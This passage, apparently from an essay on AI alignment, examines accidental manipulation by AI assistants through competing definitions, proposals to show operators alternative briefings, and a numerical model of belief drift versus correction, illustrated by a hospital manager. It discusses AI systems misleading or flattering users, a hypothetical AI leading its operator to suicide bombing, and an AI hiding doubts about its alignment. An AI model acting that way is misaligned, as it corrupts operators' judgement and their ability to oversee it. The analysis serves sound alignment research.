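Zachary Kenton and others include an incentive in their definition of manipulation, which requires that the person's response benefit the system. The hospital's assistant gains nothing from the manager's confidence, so this definition excludes its briefing. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation doesn't strictly need an incentive, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, but they expect incentives to explain a significant portion of cases in practice.

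A system has intent, in their sense, if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves some objective. The philosopher Daniel Susser and others define manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making. According to one proposed test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees it and benefits from it. The hospital's assistant does not meet the last condition.

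An auditor could also check whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If readers began to discount cheerful openings, an assistant that wanted to reassure them would try something else, while one that opened with the rehearsals out of habit would keep doing so. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower standard for manipulation, requiring only that the manipulator have some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. An assistant that wants to write a good briefing and pays no attention to its effect might meet that standard.

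Covertness means the person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. The manager doesn't know that the order of the facts is swaying her, but it is debatable whether anything is "attempting" to.

Harm is difficult to define because it requires a comparison. One proposal is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Whether the confident briefing harmed her would then depend on whether the lifts happened to work that weekend, although it misled her equally either way. Another option is to compare her views with those she would have developed naturally, but this requires defining "naturally", much as path-specific objectives require a default action.

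El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, look at how an output works on its reader. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
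3. It is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

These conditions don't include the system's intent. The confident briefing is manipulative if it works because readers give too much weight to whatever comes first. El-Sayed and colleagues' list of mechanisms includes anchoring, cherry-picking and framing by reference point, all of which an assistant can do by habit.

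They also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion does no harm as a process, but its outcome can still be harmful. In their example, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A briefing that accidentally omitted one important fact out of hundreds might be similar, or it might count as cherry-picking. The definition is clearer about order and emphasis than about innocent omissions.

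Later work has reintroduced intent. Akbulut and colleagues build on this framework but write that manipulation involves "deliberately subverting" honesty, transparency and autonomy. Shen and colleagues consider covert optimisation for an undisclosed objective critical to manipulation, although they don't require every feature in their taxonomy to be present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness, but it also warns of unintended manipulative effects. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open whether such terms apply to a system's outputs when no human intended the influence.

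| Definition | What makes influence manipulative | Is the confident briefing manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and others | The person's response benefits the system | No |
| Susser and others | Intentional, covert exploitation of weaknesses | No |
| Baron | Some aim, pursued recklessly | Perhaps |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that degrades decisions | Yes, if it works through a bias |
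| Akbulut and colleagues | Deliberate subversion of honesty and autonomy | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Mainly covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective | Probably not |

A proposed European ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, mixes the two approaches. It covers techniques whose objective or effect is to seriously distort people's behaviour, but only if they are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It would probably not cover an assistant that misleads out of habit.

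If "don't manipulate me" forbids only intentional manipulation, it changes nothing, because the hospital's assistant doesn't intend to mislead the manager. To change its behavior, she has to forbid non-adversarial manipulation, which means shifting her beliefs away from what the evidence warrants without aiming to mislead her. The assistant can obey that only if it can estimate what the evidence warrants and how she will react, so she is in effect asking it to steer her toward accurate beliefs.

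### A simple concept in a mistaken picture

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes tries to explain why manipulation is so hard to define. He argues that it is a simple idea within our ordinary picture of people, in which each person has a free will that nothing else causes. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act past Ahmed to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as Bob's instrument.

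Byrnes thinks the picture is false because Ahmed's wishes always have causes, including his biology, circumstances and what other people have told him. The better a system can predict Ahmed, the less sense it makes for the system to ask whether a choice was really his. Byrnes therefore expects that the concept might not constrain a very capable AI much. People who become good at influencing others tend to call what they do counsel or inspiration, and an AI with a goal of its own might likewise call its gradual reshaping of people's norms helpful advice.

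The hospital's assistant has no such goal, but the argument helps explain why so many definitions of manipulation exclude it. The only will we find behind the manager's decision is her own. Nobody manipulated her in the ordinary sense, even though the order of a few paragraphs determined what she did.

A reader objected that we can describe deception without mentioning free will: one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the other party acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes replied that a single example may not invoke free will, but that the idea pervades how we think about such cases. The reader's description seems good enough for many practical purposes. Without the part about serving someone's preferences, it also fits the confident briefing quite well.

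That works because there is a fact about whether the plan is safe. When influence changes what someone wants, we can't call the new desire false in the same way. Some readers proposed consent as the dividing line, since people ask therapists and coaches to change them. Another reader replied that a fair number of people who agree to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

Byrnes also considers an AI that has no stake in what people want or believe. He rejects the idea because he doubts that anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A reader suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't aim at any conclusion. An assistant built this way would make sure the manager understood how much two lift failures matter, then let her estimate the probability herself.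 This seems better than a careless briefing or one designed to lead her to 60%, although the assistant would still choose which evidence to explain.

### Learning the concept from examples

If nobody can define manipulation, perhaps an AI can learn what it is from examples. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, first tried a formula that penalises any difference between the operator's values and what they would be if the AI did nothing. He concedes that the formula would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

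Dai pointed out that the formula would also stop the AI from defending its operator against other manipulators, because they would have succeeded if it had done nothing. Harms agreed and added that, in the extreme, the AI might itself manipulate the operator, to move his values to where the outsiders would have moved them. Harms suggested making the comparison over a single short time step, which removes some of these results. The AI could then build its operator a fortress against manipulators if he asked for one.

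Harms also wants to rely on carefully selected examples, and Dai asked how Harms would collect them. Dai said he was confused about what human values are, and so about what it means not to manipulate them. He feared that the examples would mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, and that the AI would then generalise sensibly only by luck.

Harms accepted that he would have to start with a hodgepodge of conservative, uncontroversial examples from a small set of familiar tasks. He would try to identify everything that would count as manipulation in those tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. He expected the early system to make many mistakes, but mostly by being too cautious, so developers could gradually widen its permissions.

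This plan makes sense for an agent that might tamper with its off-switch or its operator's brain, because the agent can leave both alone. Passivity helps less when an assistant has to write a briefing, because it must choose what to put first. The uncontroversial examples of manipulation would also be mostly lies, threats and flattery. Subtler cases are harder to collect, because a labeler who sees only the confident briefing will probably find nothing wrong with it.

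Developers could get better examples by giving readers different briefings on the same past plans and labeling the briefings that leave readers with conclusions far from what the evidence supported. An assistant trained on these labels might learn that some openings mislead even when every sentence is true. The method needs questions whose answers someone can check, so it would not help Dai's convert.

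### Showing the operator the alternatives

The most promising proposal doesn't need a definition of manipulation. Replying to Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the valet should ideally tell the billionaire all the ways he could be convinced and ask which he would endorse. An answer would then be acceptable only if the operator still endorsed it after seeing what else the assistant could have told her.

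A reader of Byrnes's essay describes, with low confidence, a more general version from the Alignment Research Center. Each action an AI could take would eventually lead to a future version of you, and an honest AI would tell each of these future selves what happened in the other cases. The AI takes an action only if these selves, on the whole, approve of it. If an advertisement could persuade you to want the world full of paperclips, the self who saw it would approve, but nearly all the others would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it.

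We can try this on the hospital's three truthful briefings by imagining three versions of the manager, each of whom has read a different briefing and now rates all three. Each version deducts one point for every unit of distance between her own belief and the belief a briefing produces.

| Version of the manager | Confident (0.85) | Plain (0.55) | Cautious (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the confident briefing | 0 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
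| Read the plain briefing | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Read the cautious briefing | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Total | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

The plain briefing wins, and she correctly keeps the patients where they are. Nobody had to tell the assistant that the evidence supports 0.60.

But the result depends on which alternatives are counted. If the assistant had drafted two additional confident briefings that also left her at 0.85, the totals would be −0.75, −1.05 and −1.50, and the confident briefing would win. The summary of the Center's proposal acknowledges that the method needs a reasonable way to weight the possible actions and combine the verdicts. An assistant that habitually writes with confidence will tend to draft confident alternatives, so someone else should choose how they vary, for example by requiring a separate draft opening with each main fact.

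For everyday use, Shah's simpler version may be enough. Below its briefing, the assistant could add that readers who saw the lift's failures first were only about 40% confident. The manager would learn that her 85% confidence depended heavily on the order of the facts, and could weigh them again. The note would also frame the facts in some way, but a reader who sees how widely the conclusions vary is harder to mislead than one who sees only one conclusion. She would still miss any fact that all the drafts left out.

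Shah's version also helps with the convert. The AI could tell him that joining a congregation would improve his chances but may change what he believes, and that a choir or a sports club might also improve them. He would then choose before any of these groups had changed him. The vote between future selves works less well here, because the believer and the unbeliever may each reject the other's life however much they know about it. The result of the vote also depends on how the selves are weighted. In one of the reader's examples, a single experience would make someone care one unit more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. Giving equal weight to the selves with and without the experience moves the person half a unit towards cats.

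Asking first also assumes that people know how they want their values to change. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Wei Dai thinks this could take several decades or more, judging by the progress of comparable fields.

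## Whether the problem is severe but tolerable

If defending people against AI persuasion takes decades of philosophical work, anyone who wants to build an approval-directed assistant sooner has to argue that some accidental manipulation is tolerable in the meantime.

### Severe, but not a dealbreaker

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* comes closest to saying outright that the problem is severe but tolerable. After describing the assistant that accidentally turns its operator into a suicide bomber, Zhu calls accidental manipulation "a potentially severe problem" but says he doesn't consider it "a dealbreaker". Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a whole but said he might have put many small points differently, so he may not hold exactly this view.

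Zhu gives two reasons. He thinks an assistant that manipulates you by accident is no different from a very capable human assistant whose help leads you to drastic and surprising conclusions, and Christiano isn't trying to prevent such outcomes. He also thinks that the more rational you are, the fewer conclusions anyone can lead you to without hostile intent. Some people may have passed a threshold beyond which thinking for a long time without hostile pressure leads them only to correct beliefs.

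The comparison with a human assistant partly describes what the design is for, but a problem outside that purpose can still be intolerable. The guide also argues that a world run by dictators or by philosophically incompetent people would be better than one in which a machine has killed everybody. But in the discussion of his messiah story, Zhu wrote that he considers survival with most of the future's value wasted about as bad as extinction, though he admitted that this is probably an unusual position. Anyone who shares it can't call accidental manipulation tolerable just because everyone survives it.

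The broader case for tolerance, as Zhu, Christiano and others make it, rests on four premises:

- People already mislead themselves and one another without AI.
- Errors that nobody aims at don't seek out the worst outcome.
- A corrigible assistant helps its operator to find mistakes and undo them.
- Improving human judgement is a separate task with its own remedies.

All four could be true and the problem could still get out of hand, if errors built up faster than people corrected them.

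### Drift and correction

A hypothetical model makes this more precise. Let e be the gap between the hospital manager's confidence in her plans and the confidence the evidence supports. If her confidence is 0.80 and the evidence supports 0.60, then e is 0.20. Each month, her assistant's habits add d to the gap, and she removes some of it by checking plans against results and talking to colleagues.

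If she always removed a fixed share c of the gap, it would settle at d/c. With c = 0.2, even a drift of 0.03 a month would leave her only 0.15 away from the evidence. But a misled manager may correct less, because she trusts the assistant more and checks it less often. Suppose the share she removes is c − ke, where k measures how much error weakens correction, and the share can't fall below zero. Then

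Next month's error = e + d − (c − ke)e.

The error stops changing when drift equals correction, so that d = (c − ke)e. Rearranging gives ke² − ce + d = 0, and therefore

e = (c ± √(c² − 4kd)) / 2k.

This has a real solution only if c² is at least 4kd, because the amount she corrects, (c − ke)e, rises with the error at first and then falls. It peaks at c²/(4k), and if the drift d is larger than that, her corrections can never keep up with it. With c = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the peak is 0.02 a month.

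| Month | Error if drift is 0.01 | Error if drift is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.170 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.276 |
| 27 | 0.058 | 0.401 |

The error settles near 0.06 with a drift of 0.01, but keeps growing with a drift of 0.03. In month 13 it passes 0.20, which is enough to make her move patients on evidence that supports only 0.60. In month 27 it passes 0.40, the point at which she stops correcting altogether, and it then grows by the full 0.03 a month until it reaches its maximum.

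With a drift of 0.01, the larger solution of the equation is about 0.34. If a single very convincing bad argument pushed her error above that, the error would keep growing, even though her assistant's habits are mild enough for her to cope with in ordinary months.

The model may overstate the danger of large errors. A ward full of patients stuck beside a broken lift would probably make her check much harder, not less. But large errors about matters of value don't produce such visible signs.

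### People mislead one another anyway

In the comments on the messiah story, Christiano asked Zhu whether humanity with AI assistants would be worse off than humanity today. He thought you could tell the same story about a civilisation that never builds AI but gradually discovers new technologies and becomes smarter. Zhu agreed that he would expect a bad outcome in that case by default, particularly if one group with one ideology gained decisive control. In his guide, Zhu similarly writes that people's subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe, as an AI's might, and that people and AIs will each be prone to some kinds of mistakes that the other avoids.

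In the comments on Armstrong's post about the limits of corrigibility, Dai and Christiano argued about how much more AI would affect people's values than earlier changes had. Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate most or all interactions between people, and so to affect values more than any other change in communications technology. Christiano accepted that the effect would be larger, but he didn't think it would be unusually disruptive, because an aligned AI would be trying, perhaps imperfectly, to keep it small. He found it plausible that new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had already changed people's values more than AI will, and in ways people didn't endorse.

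The one drawback he saw was that when people's views drift in a less reflective way, they lose some of the chance they still have today to let those views develop in whatever way they would most endorse.

The historical comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI would spoil an otherwise reliable process, but it is a weaker reason for tolerance, because an assistant's influence adds to the influences people already face. Suppose the manager's colleagues, newspapers and wishful thinking add 0.015 to her error each month. Those influences alone would leave her error at 0.10, and the assistant's 0.01 alone would leave it near 0.06. Together they add 0.025, which is more than the 0.02 she can correct, so her error never levels off. An assistant could make up for this by helping her correct mistakes from every source, but c would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 just to bring her error back to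 0.10.

Other people also do much of the correcting. Zhu thinks humanity changes its mind when reasonable people persuade some of the powerful, who then persuade others, and everybody else roughly copies them. He worries that AI will make one group far more powerful than the rest, and that if this group pays little attention to reasonable people, the world might never become reasonable. When an able human assistant misleads his employer, her other advisers may still notice something odd. They are less likely to notice if the assistant is an AI that they consult too.

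### Errors without an aim

Unlike an enemy, an assistant with a few bad habits isn't searching for the manager's weaknesses. This is a strong reason to expect that aimless error will cause less drift than deception would, and that nothing will deliberately weaken her checks.

The errors may not cancel out, because a habit can push every briefing the same way. The suicide bomber in Zhu's guide illustrates this poorly, since a long series of nudges would have to happen to lead towards a very unusual conclusion that nearly everyone around the operator would dispute. A steady drift towards overconfidence, or towards whatever the operator already wanted to do, doesn't require that coincidence.

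An assistant's persuasiveness presumably also affects how far it can lead people by accident. Another commenter on the messiah story suggested limiting an AI's abilities or confining it to a narrow domain. Zhu said this suggestion had changed his mind more than anything else in the comment, and that limits now seemed a good way to reduce the risk. But he found it hard to imagine a system that understands people well enough to be corrigible and outdoes them at engineering or strategy without also being superhumanly persuasive.

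Some evidence supports that doubt. Costello, Looi and colleagues, in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, write that language models are already more persuasive than humans in many domains, and found that many leading models readily try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. Their test measures whether a model will attempt this on request, not whether anyone would be convinced or whether a model would make such arguments unasked, so it gives no further reason to think Zhu's example would happen by accident.

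### Help with finding mistakes

The commenter who proposed limits also defended corrigibility, arguing that a corrigible messiah might poison a few followers but, unlike an incorrigible one, would stop when someone found out and told him to. The commenter added that a messiah who believed he was doing his followers good would have no reason to hide the poison. Zhu agreed that corrigibility helps a great deal with such dangers.

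The messiah stops only if somebody tells him to, and none of Zhu's original followers would, because they drink the cyanide happily. An off-switch, an honest answer to every question and a willingness to change course all help the operator correct a mistake once she suspects it. They raise c but do little to reduce k, which measures how far being misled stops her from suspecting anything.

Dai's main objection is about this weakness. He fears that even small errors in an AI's understanding of how its user wants his values to change could grow into large ones. He sees no obvious "basin of attraction" that would prevent this, even if the AI is corrigible. A basin of attraction is a range of starting points from which a system returns to the same place, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Christiano claims that corrigibility has one, because a roughly corrigible agent will want to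 become more so, but Dai is asking whether the user's own values have one.

In the model, when the drift is 0.01, any error that starts below 0.34 rises or falls to 0.06. This range of starting errors narrows as the drift increases and disappears above a drift of 0.02.

Christiano expects something like a basin in human thought. In the comments on Zhu's guide, he wrote that he would reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, but that such differences are greatest at the beginning and should fall towards zero. He thought the way people deliberate might matter more for groups than for individuals. He gave little argument for these expectations. They also concern a person who deliberates freely, whereas the manager deliberates with the help of the assistant that influenced her.

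The same doubt applies to an AI that monitors its own corrigibility. One sceptic pointed out that learning and reflection keep changing such a system. Its self-monitoring might miss some changes, and others might reduce its desire to be corrigible or distort its idea of what corrigibility means. If that idea were distorted, the AI would check itself against the wrong standard.

### Can better judgement wait?

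Zhu and Dai call the ability people would need to resist such drift metaphilosophical competence, which means being good at telling sound philosophical reasoning from unsound. Zhu suggests that a person might count as having enough of it if following a series of suggestions, each of which they would enthusiastically endorse, is actually good for them. He doubts that anybody has enough to have their powers safely multiplied a million billion times.

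Christiano granted in the messiah discussion that AI might speed up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up deliberation, but said that different mechanisms would have to solve that problem. He defines alignment more narrowly, to exclude any difficulty that would exist with or without AI. Zhu likewise writes in the guide that the design isn't meant to produce centuries' worth of philosophical progress. Zhu adds that a thousand competent people working for ten years could do a lot for metaphilosophy, and that an AI assistant might provide similar help much faster and more cheaply.

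Dai replied that the method used to align an AI may speed up some kinds of thinking and not others. Christiano hopes to build stronger assistants out of teams of weaker ones. If these assistants turn out to be better at technology than at moral questions, choosing the method has already changed the balance, and we would have to solve both problems together. Dai allowed an exception if some independent remedy is powerful enough to outweigh the influence of the AI's design.

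In a later discussion, somebody objected that an aligned and corrigible AI would surely correct any imbalance its users disliked. Dai considered AIs that are especially good at developing nuclear weapons. One answer might be to build aligned AIs that are especially good at coordinating, so that they could agree not to develop such weapons before anyone builds the AIs that excel at developing them. But he wondered whether corrigibility would let a user override the agreement at any time. He thought that if nothing else worked, the only remedy might be to stop developing AI.

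Christiano took the general worry seriously. He thought it an especially important problem that AI might be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. His two most serious examples were gaining access to destructive technology without better coordination, and to further AI that existing alignment methods don't cover. He also agreed with Dai that it was worth listing what corrigibility can't solve, but they disagreed about how large the problems were. In another exchange with Dai, Christiano guessed that philosophical error would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", or roughly a hundred years' worth of thinking. He called this view tentative, but was much more confident that metaphilosophy and the control of AI should be treated as separate problems.

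Dai's reply shows that the two tasks can interfere. An assistant that learns from approval will probably learn fastest where people can judge its work quickly. Suppose it lets the hospital manager plan three times as many moves, so she reads three times as many briefings each month, but reports on how the moves went arrive no faster. Drift rises from 0.01 to 0.03 a month, her rate of correction stays at 0.2, and an error that would have settled near 0.06 now never settles, even though the assistant's honesty and intentions haven't changed. Neither man offered any measurement, though, and if the assistant also tripled the speed at which she learned from results, the problem would largely go away.

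Separate treatment also assumes that people's judgement will hold up until someone improves it. Dai doubts this because people may meet arguments unlike any they have had to judge before. Zhu's guide acknowledges a version of this danger for AI, warning that some weirdly compelling argument might make a group of aligned agents behave unpredictably. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects that people in a world transformed by AI will have to extend their concepts and practices to new situations, and that they will probably want AI's help. The operator would then be relying on an assistant's guidance for the questions on which she has the least experience to check it against.

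One hopeful answer is that an overseer and a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy together, which should be easier than doing so without AI. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time they build such an AI, they may have no good way to teach it philosophical skill or to recognise bad help. *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* adds that training might directly work against this skill. An AI that has learned to treat its alignment with humans as certainly right might suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on this, or come to doubt it and hide its doubt.

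Others who take Dai's problems seriously disagree about what to do. One participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the problems are very hard to make progress on now and is fairly optimistic about waiting for smart AIs to help. Another replied that if the problems are so hard, we need to slow AI down to leave time for them. A third gave a 30% or 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people want would, without special effort, be good enough at philosophy to avoid mistakes that cause an existential catastrophe.

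In terms of the model, Christiano mainly disputes that AI will add much to d, and he expects correction to stay ahead of error as people keep thinking. Dai disputes the premises about correction and separate remedies. He thinks k may be large for questions of value, and that the choice of alignment method may raise d faster than people can raise c. Neither argument depends on the assistant wanting to mislead anyone.

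### Decisions that can't be undone

In Christiano's summary of Zhu's position, which Zhu accepted, the limits of technology currently force humanity to keep thinking instead of doing anything irreversible. If AI removes those limits and gives people what they want in the short term, people may accidentally prevent future corrections, because most have no short-term desire to deliberate. The people on the lotus thrones did this when they came to disapprove of any disturbance. Christiano disagreed and said he didn't see what the story had to do with AI in particular.

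An error that settles at a low level can still lead to a permanent mistake. Suppose that each month the chance of an irreversible bad decision is a tenth of the error. An error of 0.06 then gives a chance of 0.6% a month, or 45% over a hundred months. People also make irreversible mistakes without an assistant, so this is not a decisive argument against using one. A manager whose error would be 0.10 without the assistant would have a 63% chance over the same period. But if the assistant lowers her error to 0.06 and also gives her three times as many opportunities to make an irreversible mistake, her chance rises to 84%. Christiano's own concern about destructive technology is a reason to expect more such opportunities.

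Christiano argued that approval-directed agents are unusually well suited to a world in which people haven't settled the hard questions. An agent that defers to people can start with a mistaken theory of rational choice and adopt a better one when they find it, which an agent built to keep its first theory can't do. He saw some merit in the objection that even a temporary mistake might be disastrous if a surprising philosophical problem came up, such as blackmail by a distant superintelligence. But he thought people might handle such surprises about as badly as the AI, and that the issue would be urgent only if decisions about AI involved a long-term commitment.

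That condition is hard to assess in advance. People may start consulting an assistant without intending to commit to it, then gradually lose the ability, or the wish, to decide without it. In a later exchange, someone suggested to Dai that real people could hand decisions over to an idealised version of themselves whenever they thought that would be better. Dai answered that something might corrupt people before this became possible, and that he saw no way to recover from that except through an AI whose final goal is to defer to idealised humans. Such an AI would no longer take its lead from its actual operators, so it would lose much of what made approval-direction attractive.

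A more modest policy is to delay irreversible choices. The commenter who defended the corrigible messiah wanted people to use AI first to stabilise the world, and to do more philosophy themselves before building a system to act on the conclusions. Zhu agreed. The hospital manager could do the same on a small scale by moving four patients before she moves forty. If the lift fails, she learns about a problem her briefing played down, and she can still bring the four back. A change in her values is much harder to pilot, because she would judge the result after her values had already changed.

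### What present reliance on AI changes

Some experiments on current AI systems bear on the quantities in this model, and the clearest evidence concerns drift. Cheng and colleagues found that leading systems have a steady tendency to take the user's side, and the effects of such a tendency can accumulate. But it pushes different users in different directions, so it might leave a society more divided without shifting its average opinion.

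Misled people may also make fewer corrections, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the sycophantic AI more. If developers train on thumbs-up ratings like those that Sharma and colleagues studied, misled users will also increase the drift for everyone else. But higher trust after one conversation doesn't show that people check less over several months, which is what k measures.

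The evidence on correction is mixed. Judging by Greenblatt's credulous AI reviewers, an operator who leaves the checking to another AI may correct less than she thinks. But direct questions and warning labels like those of Smith and colleagues may help her correct more.

None of these studies followed the same operators for long enough to estimate c, d or k. A hospital group could record each month how confident its managers are in their plans and compare this with how the plans turn out, which would show whether their errors are growing. To estimate k, it could put a few known mistakes in the briefings, with someone ready to step in before any patient is moved, and see whether the managers who have drifted furthest from the evidence also catch the fewest mistakes.
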